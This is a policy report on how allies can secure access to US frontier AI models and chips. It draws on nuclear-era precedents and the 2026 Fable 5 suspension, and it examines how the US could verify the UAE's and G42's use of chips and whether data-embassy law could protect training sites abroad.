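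In November 1945 President Truman and Prime Minister Attlee signed a statement that promised "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". Groves and Sir John Anderson, who advised Attlee on atomic energy, signed a longer memorandum at the same time. According to the encyclopedia article *Quebec Agreement*, the memorandum limited the cooperation to basic scientific research. Britain wanted help building plants, so this limit removed most of the promise's value.

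Congress then passed the McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The act made it a crime to give other countries a broad class of nuclear information, with no exception for Britain. News in February of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had made legislators keener on strict controls, and few of them knew of the promise to Britain. The two governments kept the Quebec text secret until 1954, though the US State Department's *Agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom governing collaboration* now directs readers to it in a published treaty series. Senator Brien McMahon reportedly told Churchill later that, had he seen the agreement, Congress wouldn't have passed the act.

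Britain could see exactly what the United States had done, but it had no penalty large enough to change the decision. It did have one useful asset, a half share of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, which the American bomb programme needed. In January 1948 Britain let the Americans have much of that ore and gave up its right under the Quebec Agreement to be asked before they used the bomb. In return it got a limited exchange of technical information. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and had knowledge of its own to trade.

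This history gives some support to supply-chain retaliation, since the ore did secure a concession, but the concession was small and came 17 months after the act. A partner that wants an enforceable promise should also make sure that the other country's legislature knows about it. A secret annex may protect sensitive details, but the core commitment, such as continued access for members, has to appear in a text that legislators have seen.

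### A court that the penalty didn't reach

The British government tried to keep its promise in the case of Binyam Mohamed, but a court overruled it. Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was in American custody at Guantánamo Bay. In 2008 his lawyers went to court in London to obtain documents for his defence. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, asked the judges not to publish their seven-paragraph summary of what American officials had told British intelligence about Mohamed's treatment. He warned that the United States might otherwise share less intelligence, including about terrorist threats.

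The judges left the paragraphs out at first, largely because of that warning, but later changed their minds. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication. By then an American court had published findings on Mohamed's treatment, so little was left to protect. The White House said that it was deeply disappointed and that the judgment would affect its decisions on sharing intelligence.

The leak was public and everybody knew who had caused it, so q was almost exactly 1. The threat still failed because judges decided on the disclosure. They had a duty to weigh open justice against the harm to security, and cutting off intelligence would have punished a government that had argued for secrecy. The United States also had a reason not to carry out the threat in full, because it relies on British intelligence in return. British ministers later said that the Americans had become more cautious,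 but the exchange continued.

The threat had more effect on Parliament. The Justice and Security Act 2013 stopped courts from ordering the disclosure of intelligence material to claimants in cases of this kind, and allowed closed hearings in more civil cases. Critics objected that it would help governments hide wrongdoing, and Mohamed's treatment was a strong example. A partner in an AI project could press for a similar law before it shares anything, but it should expect the same objection. It should also avoid sending material that a foreign court would have good reason to publish, such as evidence that the project's staff had concealed a dangerous test result.

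### The Fable 5 restriction

In June 2026 American allies again depended on a decision they couldn't influence. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose version of the model behind Mythos 5 with added safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

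National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws.

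Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had promised the government that it would look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* reports, however, that Anthropic had earlier shared Mythos with organisations in more than 15 countries. The government negotiated the terms privately. Unlike with many export restrictions, it published no explanation that could guide the next company or a foreign government.

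Britain's experience shows that a contribution to security counts for little without a penalty behind it. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but Britain got no exemption from the US ban. Sources disagree on whether it asked for one. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reports that Britain lobbied for an exemption and that Washington answered "zero chance". But vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026) relays a denial that the prime minister's spokesman gave to Politico.

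G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access. But in September, the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute's work depends on early access, so a review with no published time limit could make it much less valuable.

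The June order broke no known treaty, because the allies had no treaty right to these models. It is still good evidence of how a supplier state might treat a promise of access when it perceives an emergency. The allies noticed the cut-off within hours and knew who was responsible, but they had no penalty that Washington would have taken into account. Leicht argues that Washington was acting on a domestic concern and never seriously considered the effect on allies. If he is right, even a large penalty would have worked only if somebody had told the officials who drafted the order about it.

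*The AI Kill Switch* (Ojha) compares the Fable 5 order with the McMahon Act. Both times the United States cut off its closest ally along with everyone else, but the comparison exaggerates the damage, because the McMahon Act shut Britain out for years and the Fable 5 order lasted less than three weeks. *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) draws a comparison with Trident instead, the nuclear deterrent for which Britain relies on American technical support. Britain has accepted that dependence for decades, but with AI it could no longer assume after June that it would have access at all.

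Such a cut-off also weakens the supplier's leverage over its partners. A government keeps American secrets partly because it expects to go on receiving American chips and models. If it thinks there is a 30% chance each year that Washington will end the supply for unrelated reasons, keeping the secrets does much less to protect that supply, and the threshold in the earlier example falls from $5.4 billion to about $1 billion. A supplier state that wants its secrets kept therefore has reason to make its own promises harder to break.

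The Atlantic Council analysis suggests that American law could require the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a public model, show it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and renew the order with new evidence after 30 days. The 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened a 19-day shutdown. The written finding would have helped more, because Anthropic could have appealed it. Allied governments could ask for the same document and a right to reply to it.

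Contracts with the developer are a weaker protection. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to review their clauses on export control, suspension and force majeure (events outside a party's control). Under many such clauses, a developer owes its customers nothing if it is obeying its government. A member government needs a commitment from the supplier state itself, and a way to respond if that commitment fails.

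### Deposits

A member can hand over money at the start and lose it if it leaks. With a deposit of D that the partners take as soon as they catch the leak, the test becomes

G < q[D + Bd/(1 − d)]

In the earlier example, a deposit of $10 billion raises the threshold at q = 0.3 from $5.4 billion to $8.4 billion. The deposit matters even more when membership has only two years left, because it raises the threshold from $1 billion to $4 billion. The project can hold the deposit for some years after a member leaves, or return it in instalments, to cover secrets that remain valuable.

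The main difficulty is deciding when a member has forfeited its money. If the lead government holds the deposit and also judges the case, it gains from a guilty verdict. Honest members would also fear mistakes. A 2% chance each year of wrongly losing $10 billion costs a member $200 million a year on average, a tenth of its benefit in the example. Some governments would refuse to join on those terms. An independent panel with a high standard of proof would reach fewer wrongful verdicts but let more leakers go free, which lowers q. Members would also have to waive sovereign immunity in the deposit agreement, since governments' assets abroad are usually safe from seizure.

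The strongest member also has to post a guarantee, and money held in its own banks would be worthless for this purpose. Data centres on its partners' territory can serve instead, because the partners can switch them off. Middle powers could exchange such guarantees with each other. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that Europe open its planned AI gigafactories to countries that pay a reasonable sum and offer access to their own computers. Each side could then suspend the other's access after a breach. This works best when the two sides depend on each other about equally, which is seldom true of a supplier state and a host.

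### Limits on withdrawing money

Under Leicht's plan to lock in members' contributions, governments would own shares in the resulting company and would forfeit their contributions if they left early. He proposes this to counter American offers to individual members, not as a remedy for leaks. It could also deter leaks if the partners could cancel the shares of a member that betrayed a secret. A government with $50 billion at stake would then face an expected loss of $15 billion from leaking at q = 0.3, even if it valued nothing else about membership.

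Locking in members' money deters leaks only if the agreement gives members full ownership of their shares when they keep their promises and makes them forfeit those shares when they don't. If a member can't recover its contribution whether or not it leaks, the contribution won't affect its decision.

Another advantage of shares is that their value may fall even if nobody identifies the leaker. Suppose a leak of the weights cuts the company's value by $100 billion. A government with 5% of the shares loses $5 billion without any investigation. But it bears only a twentieth of the damage it causes. If it quietly passes the weights to an ally that doesn't compete for customers, the share price may hardly move.

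Forced commitment also has a drawback for members. A government that discovers serious abuse in a project should be able to leave without forfeiting tens of billions of dollars. Otherwise, the penalty that protects the project's secrets would also keep critical members from leaving or speaking out. The agreement could let an independent body approve a departure for cause. The departing member would then get its money back over time but remain bound to secrecy.

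### Supply-chain retaliation

Leicht's other proposal is a "coercion shield" for a project without the United States. If the United States stopped selling chips to the project, the members would restrict goods that American AI companies need, such as raw materials, the Dutch machines that print advanced chips and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. He thinks the threat could work because the United States would only have to keep selling chips to avoid the restrictions. The shortage would also hurt Nvidia, giving it a reason to use its influence in Washington on the members' behalf.

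He calls this a highly risky bet, because it would use up bargaining power that the members might need for something else. The United States could retaliate in trade or defence, and the countries that make the restricted goods would lose sales first. The Netherlands and Japan, for instance, would bear most of the cost of a ban on chip-making machines. If a project relies on this threat, its members need to agree beforehand on how they will compensate whoever carries it out.

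Retaliation is a much better response to a broken promise of access than to a leak. Everyone can see that chip shipments have stopped and who stopped them, but a member that suspects the United States of passing on its secrets may have only circumstantial evidence. Few governments would halt a major export on such evidence, and a mistaken accusation could break up the arrangement.

The supplier state faces the same problem of proportion. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, in the November 2026 rule, the US Commerce Department says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls by restricting imports or adding names to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Those penalties are too heavy for a minor breach, such as a ministry forwarding a test report to the wrong office. The partners would do better to agree in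 advance on a range of responses, from withholding new test results for a month after a careless disclosure to ending chip deliveries if a partner hands over model weights. The small penalties would be easy enough to impose every time, which would give members a reason to expect that the large ones would be imposed too.

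## Checking what a host does with the chips

A supplier state has to detect a host's misuse of chips before it can punish it. The arrangement between the United States and the UAE is the most developed attempt at detection. It centres on G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company building the 5-gigawatt campus. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. An Emirati agency inspecting G42 would be checking a company controlled by one of the country's most powerful officials, so the United States can't treat Emirati findings as independent.

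### From a company contract to a government framework

The arrangement began in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft describes it as binding and says it was developed in close consultation with both governments, but neither government is a party to it.

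In a later account of its Emirati investments, Microsoft says the agreement covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and "Know Your Customer" checks, which verify customers' identities. The companies promise to meet or exceed American standards in all these areas. Microsoft reports that it has built a compliance system based on auditing standards, but it gives no audit results. It knows G42 well, since G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft is also G42's shareholder and supplier, and would lose money if an inspection went badly.

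In May 2025 the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership together with the campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) contains the main promises. The UAE will prevent diversion, which is the transfer of chips to buyers or users barred by US law. The two countries will tighten customer checks, and only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers will be able to use the computers. Export Compliance Daily's *New US-UAE AI Partnership Will Ensure Protection of Critical Tech, Commerce Says* (2025) reports that the governments planned to create a working group within 30 days to carry out and monitor the deal. The group first met on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026).

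Export licences came slowly too. Microsoft received one in September 2025, and Smith told Semafor that the work on cybersecurity and physical security would open the way for other American cloud companies (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*). G42 got its own approval on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). It could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not list. The first batch had arrived by 8 May 2026, according to the UAE's ambassador (Khaleej Times, 2026, *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official*).

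Licences of this kind need an agreed unit. Microsoft counts its September licence as the equivalent of 60,400 A100 chips, on top of an earlier 21,500, although it is shipping GB300s. G42's limit is set in GB300s, which are far more powerful than A100s. Before counting chips, an inspector enforcing a limit in "equivalents" needs a conversion table that both sides have accepted.

### The Regulated Technology Environment

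G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of rules and equipment for the controlled part of its data centres. G42 lists four main safeguards: physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and separation of the controlled systems from all others. It says it developed them with guidance from both governments. It also says they follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures, which is a weaker claim than having passed an audit against it.

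The equipment inside is largely American. Cisco and G42 describe a deployment with Cisco's servers, network switches and firewalls and with AI chips from AMD. This lowers the risk that a Chinese supplier has built in a backdoor, but it does not affect who logs in as an ordinary user.

The RTE restricts who can access the chips. In February 2026 G42 announced that it also intended to build a "common operating picture" (COP), which would let American officials see whether the restrictions work. It would show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. How much officials can verify with the COP will depend on its methods, few of which G42 has explained.

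### Location and physical control

A common way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a correct reply arrives within three milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. From 3,000 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby unless somebody has extracted its key.

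Such a test can show that a chip hasn't gone to China. It is less useful within the region, since parts of Iran and Oman also lie within 300 kilometres of Abu Dhabi. The verifier needs several servers close by, or a visit, to tell one Emirati building from another. It also needs a rule for chips that don't respond, because they could be either stolen or broken. The rule could require the host to show an inspector every such chip within a week.

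On a visit, inspectors compare serial numbers with delivery records. They can check a random sample instead of all 35,000 chips. If 350 chips are missing, a sample of 300 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 35 are missing, the same chance requires a sample of about 2,900. The inspectors must give little notice and draw the sample themselves, because a host that chose the sample would pick chips that are there.

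Physical control also covers locks, guards, staff access and the handling of broken hardware. A technician who removes a chip reported as faulty could be stealing a working one, so the host should keep such chips under seal until the verifier has recorded them.

### Users, logs and workloads

Most forbidden uses don't require moving a chip. A customer abroad can rent computing time over the internet, so the host has to know who its customers are. Screening means checking a customer's identity and owners against lists of forbidden parties, and checking the purpose of its work.

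Identifying who uses the chips gets harder with each layer of resale. Suppose an approved cloud provider has 200 business customers, and 20 of them resell computing time to 20 clients each. The provider has screened its 200 customers but not the 400 clients using the same chips. A shell company can also pass every check on paper while working for somebody else. The contract therefore has to require each reseller to identify its clients, and the verifier has to be able to test some of those identifications.

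A verifier can check whether the job logs are complete by adding up the hours. In a 30-day month, 35,000 chips provide 25.2 million chip-hours. If the logged jobs, idle time and repairs add up to only 22.7 million, about a tenth of the hours are missing, equivalent to about 3,500 chips running all month. Electricity readings can show whether chips listed as idle were busy.

G42 would keep these logs itself, so the United States needs a way to detect edits. The system can add to each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If G42 sends the latest fingerprint to Washington every hour, nobody can later change an old entry without causing a mismatch. But this doesn't catch a job that the system never recorded or one that it recorded under a false name. To catch those, the verifier needs measurements that the host doesn't control, such as readings from sealed meters or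 from the verifier's own monitoring devices.

The most ambitious part of G42's plan is to track workloads, using cryptography for "token-level tracking" across its controlled clusters. G42 doesn't define "token," which in AI means a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, but in computer security can mean a digital pass that proves a user's identity. Tracking passes would strengthen the user checks. Counting text fragments would measure how much work the chips did but not its purpose, since a permitted customer and a forbidden one can produce the same count.

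Detailed tracking also reveals what the tenants are doing. Reuters reports that Oracle chairman Larry Ellison has said the first phase of the campus will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to advanced AI models. If Washington could monitor those workloads in real time, it would learn a great deal about how the Emirati government works. At the March meeting, UAE officials told their American counterparts that they wanted to align more closely with US technology and standards but preserve their sovereign decisions. The two sides will have to decide whether American officials see raw records, totals or only an alert when something breaks the rules.

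### What is running and what is planned

Both G42 and the US government say the RTE is running. G42 (2025) described it as approved under Commerce Department guidelines, and in April 2026 the State Department called it "already operational", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The State Department's statement is better evidence than G42's, although the department also promotes the partnership. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington promised regular audits. No known published audit would let an outsider judge how well the controls work.

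The COP is much less certain. In November 2025 G42 wrote that its chip licence built on "a common operating picture" developed by the two countries, as if one existed. Three months later it announced its "intent to develop" one. In April the State Department reported that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the idea. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which dates from July 2026 or later, calls it a pilot, yet describes it in the present tense as a system that tracks every token and gives American partners a real-time view. The safest reading is that G42 is testing some part of it. Officials shouldn't count on it until someone outside G42 confirms which functions work and on how many chips.

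American officials have sometimes described the plan more confidently than its status justifies. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee in February that it could give policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) also quotes him calling it a pilot "on a voluntary basis". A company can withdraw from voluntary monitoring, so the supplier state would need to make the COP a condition of further chip deliveries before relying on it.

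Even if everything worked as planned, each control would confirm only part of what a host promises:

| Promise | Control | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips stay in the country | Timed replies, serial-number checks | Approximate position; that sampled chips are present | Who uses them |
| Only approved staff can reach them | Locks, screening, entry records | Who had permission and who entered | Whether an approved person works for someone else |
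| Only approved customers use them | Identity checks, account logs | Which account ran a job | Who stands behind the account; unrecorded jobs |
| Customers keep to permitted uses | Workload tracking | Size, length and timing of jobs | What the chips trained, which needs proof from the run itself |

### The July 2026 rule

While G42 was still working on these checks, the United States made it easier for the UAE to buy chips. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Commerce Department removed the UAE from two groups of countries subject to restrictions on chemical, biological and missile technology from 10 July. It also put the country in Group A:5, whose members get the most favourable access to exceptions from export licensing. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the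 rule widens access to licence exceptions, correcting some press reports that implied the UAE could now buy anything it liked.

For advanced AI chips, the department still requires a licence unless the recipient and every end user are approved:

| Recipient in the UAE | Needs a licence for advanced AI chips? | When the approval ends |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No date |
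| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No | 6 April 2027, unless the Commerce Department acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No date |
| Any other company | Yes, though it can apply for approval | – |

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips for parties on the list. The Commerce Department must decide on new applicants within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. It weighs each applicant's compliance record case by case, but 30 days leaves little time to inspect a data centre.

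The change matters for verification because the department had attached security and reporting requirements to the November 2025 approval. The July rule mentions neither the RTE nor the COP, so its text does not require G42 to use the controlled environment for chips bought without a licence. The department may have preserved those requirements in documents it hasn't published. It also expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, and so will have fewer chances to question buyers.

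American restrictions on particular end uses and end users still apply after approval, although the rule lifts several missile-related ones for the UAE. The approval of government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or contractors. But the armed forces can now receive chips for their own data centres, and the RTE that G42 describes covers only G42's infrastructure. The ambassador's promise that approved Emirati organisations will follow the RTE may or may not include the military. Inspectors who checked only G42 could therefore find everything in order and miss a large share of the country's chips.

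The Commerce Department justified the change partly by the UAE's export controls and partly by its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the change to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. Military help is a reason to reward an ally, but it doesn't show what the ally runs on its chips.

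G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they don't "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a clause and didn't know how G42 could satisfy it. The clause might require G42 to incorporate in an American state, sell a majority stake or put its most sensitive business under a separate board. G42 said that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all applicable requirements. It has reportedly held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

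American ownership would make it easier for US authorities to demand G42's records and punish its managers. But the data centres would still be on Emirati soil, with Emirati guards and power, so the United States would need the same checks on the chips. An official negotiating the renewal could get more from a clause that ties continued access to a working COP and an outside audit than from a change in the company's nationality.

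### Diversion, remote access and unpublished terms

Worries about diversion come mainly from G42's past. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the CIA sent an officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether Sheikh Tahnoon could be trusted with American chips. US intelligence believed that China was trying to use its relationship with G42 to gain access to American technology. G42 later removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and strengthened its compliance, and Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside checks.

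According to *U.S. Barters Advanced Chips for UAE’s Role in Terrorist War on Iran*, an article in Kayhan, POLITICO saw internal memos in which Commerce Department staff warned, before the July rule, that wider access for Emirati firms could help American technology reach China. Kayhan is an Iranian newspaper openly hostile to the UAE, so an official should read POLITICO's original report before relying on this account. The warning is plausible, given the history that the Wall Street Journal describes.

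The Commerce Department answers in the July rule that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to stop smuggling networks. Helberg told Congress that the UAE has acted when Washington raised concerns about dealings with China, and that such concerns apply to most American partners, including Canada. These replies show a working relationship, but neither says how many inspections took place, what share of the chips inspectors found in place, or in how many cases they found a problem. Publishing those three figures would answer the critics better and reveal little about any tenant.

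Remote access is harder to police than smuggling because the chips stay in the data centre when a forbidden user rents time on them. The July rule requires approval for all end users but has no separate provision for customers who use the chips over a network. The later American rule addresses part of this by making exporters find out who uses foreign data centres, but an exporter will often have to rely on what the data centre's operator says about its customers. The COP's user checks would help more with this problem than its location checks, so G42 should build them first if it has to build the system in stages.

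Outsiders also don't know exactly what the parties have promised. Neither the Commerce Department's statement nor Microsoft's descriptions give the terms in enough detail to test compliance. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States received for relaxing its controls in July. An Abu Dhabi investment firm bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, and EnterpriseAM reports that Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced chip approvals.

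Both governments have a fair argument for keeping some terms secret, since a published guard schedule or list of alarms would help an intruder. That argument doesn't justify secrecy about who inspects, how often, and what happens after a violation. Congress or an allied government could ask for those terms, which would reveal nothing about the site's defences.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

In November 2025 the United States gave Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, the same approval as G42, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the joint approval as a regulatory precedent. The two countries' terms have since diverged. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that the UAE now has a standing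 status, whereas Saudi Arabia has a licence that Washington can revoke for a specific product or user.

Park attributes the gap partly to the UAE's closer defence ties and partly to compliance, which may look "more legible to Washington" in the UAE because of the export control officer there. It isn't clear whether Humain is subject to a similar arrangement. The UAE and Saudi Arabia don't clearly differ in their links to China. G42 has given up its Huawei ties, but Emirati state funds still invest in China, and Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

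The Saudi licence therefore gives Washington a small penalty it could readily impose. Withdrawing G42's status would disrupt a $30 billion project in which OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco have a stake, so Washington would probably hesitate. But there is no public evidence about Humain's controls, so it is unclear whether either host is better at keeping its promises.

### One campus or many sites

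The physical layout of the project may also change. Reuters reported on 11 September 2026 that the UAE was quietly revising its plans because of the war with Iran. Iranian attacks had damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March. Four anonymous sources familiar with the matter expected a network of data centres across the UAE instead of a single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were also considering underground sites, including some inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.

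G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review, which doesn't contradict the report. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI called Stargate UAE, is expected to continue at its present site with added protection. Its first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026, although the UAE Embassy puts the figure at 500. The later phases are therefore likely to be dispersed, but Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan.

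More sites would make inspection considerably harder. Suppose inspectors visit one randomly chosen site each month, and the host misuses one site for three months. They are certain to visit that site during those months if it is the only one, but the chance falls to 27% if there are ten. Inspectors could make more visits or rely more on remote checks, which cost little extra per site. Dispersal would therefore make a working COP more valuable and a faulty one more damaging.

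Building underground also removes a check that needs nobody's permission, because a hall inside a mountain is much easier to hide from outsiders than a large data centre on the surface. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that military systems on the same site would give the host another reason to keep inspectors out. The first phase already stands near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and this is more of an obstacle for an international inspector than for an American one.

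In wartime, the chips' locations also need to be kept secret. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the Stargate site. If Iran obtained a live map of every chip in the UAE, it could use it as a target list. The verifier could keep exact positions in a sealed system and tell most officials only whether each chip is at an approved site. The July rule already leaves the address column blank for G42 and Core42.

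### A checklist for judging a host's assurance

An official can put these questions to any host, and should ask for documents or a demonstration in reply:

1. **Who is bound?** Look for a signature by the host state as well as its company, and for a duty that survives the end of a licence requirement.
2. **Which chips are covered?** The list should include those of the armed forces, state-owned companies and foreign tenants, with a common unit for counting them.
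3. **Which controls work today?** Ask for the date each one started, the number of chips it covers and the name of someone outside the company who has seen it operate.
4. **Who chooses what to inspect?** The verifier should pick the sites, serial numbers and customer files, at short notice.
5. **Who holds the original records?** If the host does, the verifier needs regular fingerprints of the log and at least one measurement that the host can't alter.
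6. **How far does customer screening go?** It should reach the clients of resellers and the owners behind shell companies.
7. **What do the inspectors see of the tenants' work?** Developers should know before they move in, and should be able to object to anything that the agreed checks don't require.
8. **Who pays and appoints the auditor?** An auditor whom the host can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. Both governments should receive the findings at the same time.
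9. **Has anyone tried to cheat?** The verifier can unplug a few chips without warning, or open an account through a shell company, and time how long the host takes to notice and report it.
10. **What happens if the host refuses a check?** The agreement should set a deadline of days, after which chip deliveries stop until inspectors get in.

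## Keeping the host out of the training run

A developer that trains abroad needs protection from the host, which the supplier state also inspects. The host controls the land, the power supply and usually the building. It could copy the weights in secret, order the developer's staff to hand them over, or seize the site. American developers may accept those risks because building at home has become harder. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area.

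### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia keeps backup copies of ten state databases, including its population and land registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg, according to e-Estonia (2020). The 1961 Vienna Convention protects embassies, but it was unclear whether a court would extend that protection to servers. Laura Kask, an Estonian lawyer, explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question. It signed a separate agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017. Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés published the agreement in *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), with a commentary in which the government stresses that the data centre is not legally an embassy.

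The agreement is a good starting point for a drafter, but a training site would need several changes:

| Subject | Estonia and Luxembourg | What a training tenant should add |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | No Luxembourg official, soldier or police officer may enter without Estonia's approval; the parties presume approval in a fire or similar emergency | A tenant's representative on site day and night, who accompanies any emergency crew |
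| Search and seizure | The rooms, equipment and data are exempt | Cover for leased chips and for private companies |
| Communications | Estonia may use encryption and diplomatic couriers; Luxembourg may not censor or restrict traffic | An explicit right to send weights out of the country |
| People | No immunity | Protection from orders to reveal keys or passwords |
| Disputes | Negotiation, then a binding decision by three arbitrators | An emergency arbitrator who can act within days |
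| Ending the agreement | Either side may leave with 24 months' notice | Nothing; the notice period is longer than a typical run |

The agreement covers only what belongs to the Estonian state. A private developer can't sign a treaty, so its home government would have to sign one that lists the company's machines. Immunity for the tenant's property won't cover chips that a host company owns and rents out, as may happen on a campus that the host builds.

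Arbitration would also come too late. Each side has two months to appoint an arbitrator, and neither can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make any missing appointments until three months have passed. By then, a host that had seized a site could have kept it through most of a training run. Luxembourg and Estonia can accept this because they are allies inside the EU, and EU law governs their agreement. A developer in the Gulf would have no shared court to turn to.

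Total immunity would also create a problem for the supplier state, whose inspectors need to enter the site. The agreement should therefore name them as authorised visitors and limit what they may examine.

Few states have followed Estonia. The Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* mentions one other, Monaco, which opened its own e-embassy in July 2021. The Estonian site stores backups, so it is not a precedent for a foreign tenant that runs tens of thousands of chips and draws as much power as a city.

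### Saudi and Emirati plans

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published for consultation a draft Global AI Hub Law that comes much closer to what a developer needs. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the draft's "data embassies" as private data centres that would host a foreign entity's data and services under foreign law. The draft has three types of hub, including a "Private Hub" that a guest country would operate alone, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025).

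The kingdom also wanted AI chips. Analysts told Computer Weekly that the law would help it obtain American chips that export controls had blocked. But CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the government has not enacted the draft law, and no later enactment is publicly known.

A different Saudi scheme is in force, but it does not grant immunity, and a tenant could easily misread it. Rules for four special economic zones, one of them for cloud computing, took effect on 16 April 2026. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Approves Governance Regulations For Four Special Economic Zones* explains that companies in the zones are exempt from the ordinary laws on companies, commercial registration and trade names, but not from Saudi law altogether. The exemptions make it easier to set up a business but do not prevent a search.

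No publicly known Emirati law or treaty gives a foreign training site such immunity. Financial free zones such as Abu Dhabi Global Market have their own commercial law and courts, which helps in a contract dispute, but Emirati criminal law still applies there. As far as public documents show, American tenants of the Abu Dhabi campus depend on contracts and on good relations between the two governments.

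### Where immunity stops

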